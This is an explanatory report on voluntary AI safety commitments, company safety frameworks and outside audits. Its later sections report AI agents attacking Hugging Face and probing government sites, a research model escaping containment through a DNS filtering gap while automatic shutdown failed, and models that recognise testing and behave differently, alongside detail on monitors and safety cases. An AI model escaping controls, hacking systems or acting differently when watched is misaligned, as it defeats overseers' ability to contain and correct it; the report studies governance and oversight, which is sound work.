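The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company also did something that undermined them.

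### What the scores leave open

Companies may have kept a promise without publishing evidence that they did. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well but not disclose how, since the details could help a thief. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of poor security, though it does mean that outsiders had little reason to believe the security promise.

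A lack of published evidence comes closer to a broken promise when the promise was to report publicly. Only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations of their main model: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the other 11 hardly developed models of their own, which is one reason Wang and colleagues recommend different promises for different kinds of company.

The scores don't measure what companies would have done without the commitments. In March 2023, OpenAI described how outside experts had red-teamed GPT-4. It promised the White House such tests four months later. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the first group's business practices already suited the commitments.

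The Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, is more likely to have resulted from the pledge. Companies had promised to establish or join a body for sharing safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum the same month, though they may already have been planning it.

These scores describe documents from 2024, and the leading companies have since replaced the models concerned. Wang and colleagues published the reason and source for every score, so others could score current documents the same way.

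### A document and a date in Seoul

The Seoul summit produced another eight commitments, signed by 16 organisations, nine of which had also signed the White House commitments. This group was more international, and included France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

Much of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was flexible. Companies would assess a model's risks before deploying it, but they would assess risks before and during training, and consider outside evaluations, only "as appropriate".

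One commitment was firmer because it had a deadline and anyone could check whether a company had met it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that signatories had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. METR (2025), an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analysed nine more in March 2025, most of which had appeared close to the deadline. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all 12. The table compares that list with the original signatories.

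| Original Seoul signatories | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Framework on METR's list | 10 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| Similar document, according to METR | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| Neither | 4 | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The last four may have published something that METR did not count. xAI only partly met the deadline, because its February document was a draft. It missed its own three-month target for a final version, which came out in August 2025.

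This is the best evidence that a government pledge on AI changed what companies published. Nine companies produced a framework within about ten months of the summit, and the bunching near the deadline is hard to explain without the pledge. The evidence does not show whether the frameworks altered any decision about a model.

### Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. It published a short model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

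Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. It had earlier said the model card was missing because the March release was experimental.

The label is a weak excuse, because Google opened the model to all users of its chatbot within days. But it is hard to prove that Google broke the commitments. The Seoul signatories promised to be open with the public about how they assess risks, except where the information was dangerous or commercially sensitive, but they set no deadline for reporting on each model. The 2023 commitments listed what a safety report should contain but not when it was due. A promise to publish the report by the day of release would have made it clear whether Google had broken its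 word.

### The 2026 Joint Commitment

By September 2026, AI models had broken into outside computer systems during tests at several companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord, described in its text as a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX.

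The industry largely wrote the Trump AI accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the draft before a White House lunch and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed, although both had signed the earlier commitments in 2023 and in Seoul.

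Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, and that stop it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
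- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that tests the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure problems are fixed

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The second layer addresses a known failure. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A team that checks the controls would help here only if executives had to act on its findings. OpenAI had also failed Wang and colleagues' test of whether a company empowers its trust and safety team.

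### The dates agreed in December

The administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, took over the follow-up. In October it told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December it agreed dates with the six signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

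| What each company has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

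The dates make the accord more useful because a company can now miss a deadline. But several deadlines are easy to meet. A company that already has a safety team can present it as the new one. It has to hire an auditor by New Year, but the accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The company only has to aim to convene a board committee.

Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether the companies have complied, because the roadmap is the only item a company has to announce. A company could meet every deadline without publishing its auditor's report, even if that report was damning.

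Reports differ on whether the dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding deadlines" but adds that it is unknown whether missing them would have any repercussions. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". That description fits better because no penalty is known.

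### Is the accord worth having?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. He has also argued that existing law would punish companies that neglected security, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Safety advocates answer that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Trump argued that AI models are so complex that outsiders can hardly inspect them, but the accord calls for outside auditors.

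Londono (2026) gives more qualified support in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants companies to slow down development, signed the framework and called it "a start".

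Speed is a reasonable argument for the agreement. Congress was at an impasse, and six rival companies agreed on a common structure within about a week of Zuckerberg first raising the idea. The text also allows the measures to be made law later, as the EU did with parts of its hate speech code.

The most detailed criticism comes from Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official who negotiated security agreements with companies involved in foreign investment. American law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" have the four layers. A company without those layers would therefore not be breaking the pact. The signatories used "will" only for meeting regularly to set standards,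 and Martin finds the pact less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

He also argues that the accord does not change the companies' incentives. Shifting money and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer pays only if safety work earns at least as much per dollar. The unaudited pledge in the example of the 100 firms had the same weakness.

The one "will" could still matter. Competition law can stop rivals from agreeing on restraints, and it helped keep Responsible Care's penalties weak. Martin thinks Trump's signature could signal that the government would tolerate companies working together on safety, though he is unsure whether anyone intended that.

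Representative Ro Khanna, another critic, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in how companies compete would reduce the risks.

Companies may also have signed the accord to head off a law. A week before the signing, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major harm, and congressional elections were five weeks away. That fits Maxwell and colleagues' model. But the hacking incidents alone gave companies a reason to act, and signing did not end the pressure for legislation. In early December, Bill Gates asked Congress in an open letter for immediate legislation, including a standalone AI regulator.

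### The Dumfries House Principles

In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed ten principles for responsible AI development. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after King Charles III invited the companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland. Under the principles, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control of them.

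LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind the signatories. They are worded more like Google's original ethics principles than like the Joint Commitment, and breaches would be as hard to prove as breaches of Google's principles. Microsoft signed them but not the accord with the auditors, possibly because principles require less of a company.

### Comparing the three rounds

| | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Joint Commitment 2026 |
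|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16 at first | 6 |
| Precision | Eight broad promises, with some detail on testing and reporting | A published framework, with much else "as appropriate" | Four layers of control, with no standard for how well they must work |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework | Five steps by the end of January 2027 |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody, but anyone can see whether a framework exists | An auditor the company hires, reporting to its board |
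| Penalty | None | None | None announced |

The Seoul commitments did best on the one point that called for a specific product by a public deadline, with a result outsiders could see. The 2023 commitments were broader, but a research team had to make 480 separate judgments to estimate whether companies had kept them, and that estimate covered only documents.

The Joint Commitment is the only one of the three that gives outsiders a reason to look at evidence the public can't see. That could be a large improvement, but fewer companies signed it, and the public may never learn what the auditors find. The task force could easily fix much of this by asking each company to publish its auditor's name, what the auditor may examine, and a date for a public summary of the results.

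## Frontier AI companies' own safety frameworks

At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but each company decided most of what its framework would contain, applies it itself, and can rewrite it. Outsiders can still check a framework more easily than a set of ethics principles, because it ties stated model abilities to stated company actions.

### From a threshold to a decision

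The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. For each, it defines two levels of ability, High and Critical. In August 2026, a new model called Astra came up against the Critical level for cyberattacks.

1. The threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

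2. The test. OpenAI ran internal evaluations of Astra, consulted experts and concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities. This is a cautious standard. A successful attack proves that a model has the ability, but a failed one may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

3. The safeguards. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards are. For Astra they included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitors that read its written reasoning.

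4. The decision. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Nobody outside the company has a vote.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. The threshold for that level is fairly specific, but the required response is much less so, since the people who want to release a model also judge whether its risks are "sufficiently" reduced.

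### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and each higher level required stricter protection against misuse and theft. Its key promise, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

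Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, replaced the broad levels with narrower thresholds, each paired with required safeguards. Anthropic said it wanted more flexibility after a year of using the policy. It lengthened the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six, and admitted that it had finished one round three days late. It also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

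The largest change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them. Version 3.0 drops the commitment to pause. Anthropic now lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, publishes a roadmap for its own safeguards, and issues regular risk reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. METR has since reviewed part of one report. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

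Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation for the change. The argument has some force, because if one careful company stops while three careless ones continue, the danger is nearly the same and the careful company loses its influence over the technology. In Anthropic (2026), the company described the original policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. It had hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would turn it into law. Several rivals did publish frameworks, but American law still did not require a pause.

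But the same competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause was valuable only because keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as open to revision, but never as conditional on what other companies did.

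Both sides have a point about the old text. Since 2024 it had allowed weaker safeguards if a rival raced ahead, so it was not unconditional. But that exception covered one particular situation and came with its own duties, whereas version 3.0 removed the general rule. There is no public sign that Anthropic ever reached the point where it would have had to pause, so the promise was apparently never tested.

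Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps the structure of version 3.0, including an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated high or below. OpenAI also set up a Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

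The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from its tracked risks. OpenAI argued that the danger did not meet its definition of severe harm and that other company policies could deal with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, and the old definition supports him. Under that definition, a critical model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which seems severe enough to track. Political manipulation is also hard to measure, which may have made the category unattractive.

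Under a clause added in the same revision, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's later change because it relaxes particular requirements after a competitor's release, and the public would be told.

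Critics worried more about what the new version left vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one, with more attention to models that act against their developers' wishes inside the company. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can therefore revise the Preparedness Framework more freely than the document it wrote for regulators, and in August it announced that it would do so.

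### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. It defined thresholds called Critical Capability Levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers did not intend (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). Google DeepMind published Version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, the day Google removed the list of excluded uses from its AI Principles. Google also noted that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

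Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, released in September 2025, added harmful manipulation, a kind of risk that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework five months earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) also "sharpened" its definitions so that thresholds would identify only the threats that needed the strictest treatment. This change could focus the framework better or reduce how often the company has to act.

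Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, addresses part of that worry. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes two main changes. Google now assesses and reduces some risks when a model reaches a Tracked Capability Level, which comes before a critical level. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to protect better against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. These changes are the clearest examples of a leading company tightening its framework.

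Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to withhold a high-risk model until it had reduced the danger and to stop developing a critical-risk one. But a model reaches either level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same ability, Meta's might not reach either level.

xAI used numbers in its framework of August 2025. One condition for releasing a model was that it lie in fewer than half of its answers on a test that puts it under pressure to be dishonest. Anyone running the test could tell whether xAI had met this target. It is also a very undemanding one.

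Each of the three leading companies has at some point made its safeguards partly dependent on what competitors do. This protects a careful company from losing to a careless one, but it also lets one company's weak safeguards spread. If OpenAI relaxes a rule because of xAI, Anthropic can cite OpenAI's change to justify relaxing its own rule.

### Safeguards that came on at a threshold

The best evidence that a framework changed a company's conduct is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its testers could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. Version 2 of the company's policy required stronger protections, known as ASL-3, in that case. Anthropic therefore tightened security around the model's weights and added classifiers, smaller models that block dangerous questions and answers in real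 time. No incident had prompted these measures, and the classifiers used computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions.

However, Anthropic introduced the safeguards and the model on the same day, so the rule caused little visible delay. It also had years to prepare for a threshold it had written itself. OpenAI did something similar two months later, treating its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. Because both companies added safeguards at about the same time, neither gave the other much of an advantage.

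The frameworks did not require some of the strictest limits on releases. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix security flaws, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. Since a company can hold back a product for safety reasons without a framework requiring it, it is harder to credit a framework when a company that has one holds back a product.

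Astra is a better test because OpenAI acted under two pressures at once and treated models differently. In July 2026, weeks before the Astra finding, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though Astra was not involved. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards in place, as the framework required. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

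OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, helps separate the two influences a little. OpenAI required its new monitoring system for all trial-and-error training and tool-based evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High. The Hugging Face incident is the natural explanation for this requirement. For Astra alone, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of the model with tools from 7 August, the day it announced the finding. The framework plausibly caused this extra step.

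OpenAI continued some Astra work. This is consistent with the rule to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards, because it specified them at almost the same time. But the sequence shows that a halt may mean little when the company that must stop also decides what is needed to restart.

### The August pause

OpenAI also disclosed on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers reward successful attempts. The company did not give the dates of the pause. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it did smaller tests.

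The framework did not require this pause for models below the Critical level. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities, and wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The incident probably mattered more than Astra's abilities. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) traces OpenAI's first halt to the disclosure of that attack.

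OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored. It also reported that the safeguards were very costly and delayed its research. A company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen cheaper measures.

Contrary signs appeared in the same weeks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. The work may have continued under another structure, but outsiders could not see who was doing it.

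### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access contacted a public chatbot during a search task. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web. The model reached the chatbot through a gap it found in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, however, and staff needed about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a rule that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. By that standard, the response seems to have been about two hours late.

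OpenAI had written a safety case, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough, for the training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, OpenAI stopped the run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would not resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run instead.

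This is the closest any company has come to stopping because a written safety argument had failed. But an incident exposed the failure, and OpenAI was also under political pressure, so a company with no framework might well have paused too. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The Senate was already investigating the Hugging Face attack.

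OpenAI lifted the pause on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. Condon reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for AI development to slow down. Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally partly because its rivals would carry on. A shared slowdown might therefore suit it better, though competition law could make one hard to agree.

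### What a safety case adds

OpenAI set out its first guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, during the pause. It proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working procedures and incident investigations. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings surprises, which makes safety cases harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

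Under a capability threshold, a company is supposed to act once a test finds a dangerous ability. A safety case has to justify the activity in advance, and it lists assumptions that can turn out to be wrong. Suppose a network barrier fails in 1 run out of 100, and monitoring with automatic shutdown fails to stop 1 escape in 10. If the failures are independent, a model escapes in 1 run out of 1,000. If any model that gets past the barrier can also get past the monitoring, it escapes in 1 run out of 100. A reviewer can ask for evidence that the failures are independent, which is more useful than asking whether a model seems safe.

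After the escape, OpenAI moved its frontier training offline and had its strongest models attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the models found, including new routes to the internet and escapes from hardened virtual machines, which are software copies of a computer meant to contain a program. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

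These measures address the September failure, and some are easy to verify with access to the company's systems. But OpenAI writes and reviews its own cases, and the argument that failed in September became public only because the company described it.

### Late reports and short tests

Companies have also fallen short of what their frameworks or related promises led people to expect. Google, for example, published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model. That same month, OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to continue publishing its findings with each frontier release. These positions are compatible only because OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models. xAI published Grok 4's model card about six weeks after releasing the model in July 2025.

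Testing periods have also become shorter. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves time on standard questions but helps less with unexpected behaviour, which took months to find in GPT-4. In 2024, employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had compressed the tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

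None of this proves that a company released a model it should have held back. Most of the frameworks set no minimum testing time, so rushing a test did not violate them.

### Rules that moved when a model reached them

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before applying it to Claude Opus 4. The revised standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who have access to the systems that handle the model's weights and try to steal them. Anthropic listed the revision in the policy's changelog, and stopping such insiders is very difficult. But the company had promised the stricter version before it had to meet it, then narrowed it when it was about to have to.

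In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in cyberattack capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, which the group thought the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the text was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Because OpenAI could interpret its own rule after the release, the rule gave outsiders little to rely on.

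As its models became more capable and competition grew, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. OpenAI's 2026 revision instead added requirements, after its safeguards had failed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also links the rewrite to Astra's approach to the Critical threshold. Companies seem more willing to tighten a framework after a safety failure has embarrassed them.

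### Outside grades

SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded 12 companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, only one of which was safety frameworks. They used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. The table shows the overall results on a US-style grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points.

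| | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.08) |
| Meta | 22% | D (1.10) |
| xAI | 18% | D (1.17) |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both sets of grades, but no company does well in either. The grades differ for Meta, whose written framework scored slightly better than Google DeepMind's but whose overall record scored far worse. That is possible because SaferAI graded the documents, while the Index also covered matters such as the harm done by current products and how much a company tells the public.

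SaferAI's scores are low partly because it compares AI companies with older industries, which have had decades to work out acceptable accident rates. Its most useful finding, which avoids that problem, is that a company combining the best practices already in the 12 frameworks would score 52%, far above any actual company. The frameworks most often lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear threshold for pausing development.

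Anthropic came first in both gradings while its policy still contained a commitment to pause. The company removed the commitment less than three months after the Index appeared.

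## Outside audits of AI safety frameworks

SaferAI and the AI Safety Index graded companies mostly on what they had published. An auditor checking whether a company followed its framework needs access to its records, models and staff, and has to be willing to report bad news. The best evidence on how to get honest reports comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

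### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains how audits were corrupted because plants chose and paid their own auditors. A plant could shop around and make payment depend on the result, so auditors known for leniency got more work. Lenient audits also cost less to produce. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At those prices some auditors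 were evidently inventing readings, and an honest auditor who charged the full cost would have lost the business.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the arrangement at about half of 473 plants, picked at random, in 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated 20% of the measurements.
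- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, they reported that 93% of plants complied, but the colleges found 59% over the limit. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just below it, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from recruiting better auditors.

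The plants with reformed audits then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the worst polluters had the most to fear from an accurate audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

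The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it had no separate control group. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and recheckers might have started to collude later.

### Four claims in a safety framework

Auditors can measure pollution in agreed units and check each other's measurements, but some claims in a safety framework are much easier to check than others. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest breaking each promise into controls that a reviewer can mark as implemented or not. For example, if a company promises to keep a safety case accurate after it releases a model, the controls might include two named people who monitor the safety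 case, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release.

The table applies the same approach to four claims that companies with frontier safety frameworks commonly make.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran the required test | Dated logs and results, and a rerun of a sample | Documents, plus access to the model |
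| The model did not cross the threshold | Test results, and reasons to think the tests would have found the ability | Access to the model, then judgement |
| A safeguard was in place | Records for the whole period, and attempts to get past it | Access to working systems |
| A named person made the decision | A dated approval, and the evidence that person saw | Documents and interviews |

An auditor can most easily confirm whether a test took place, and could use dated records to find a lapse like Anthropic's late round of tests in 2024. Documents are weaker evidence that the company tested the model it uses, since it may have changed the model afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical signatures that would let an auditor check whether the tested model matches the one in use.

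Safeguards are harder to check from documents. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that block dangerous questions, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, and finding it made the company's earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk look too favourable. During those months an employee could honestly have told an auditor that the classifiers were running. To find the gap, the auditor would have had to send dangerous questions through the system or examine its logs.

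An approval email can show who made a decision and when, but not whether that person had read the test results or felt able to refuse, so the auditor also needs to talk to staff. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements or stand to benefit from a launch. They suggest private interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

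The claim about thresholds matters most and depends most on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Once a model passes nearly every test, the tests no longer show how much more it can do. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment.

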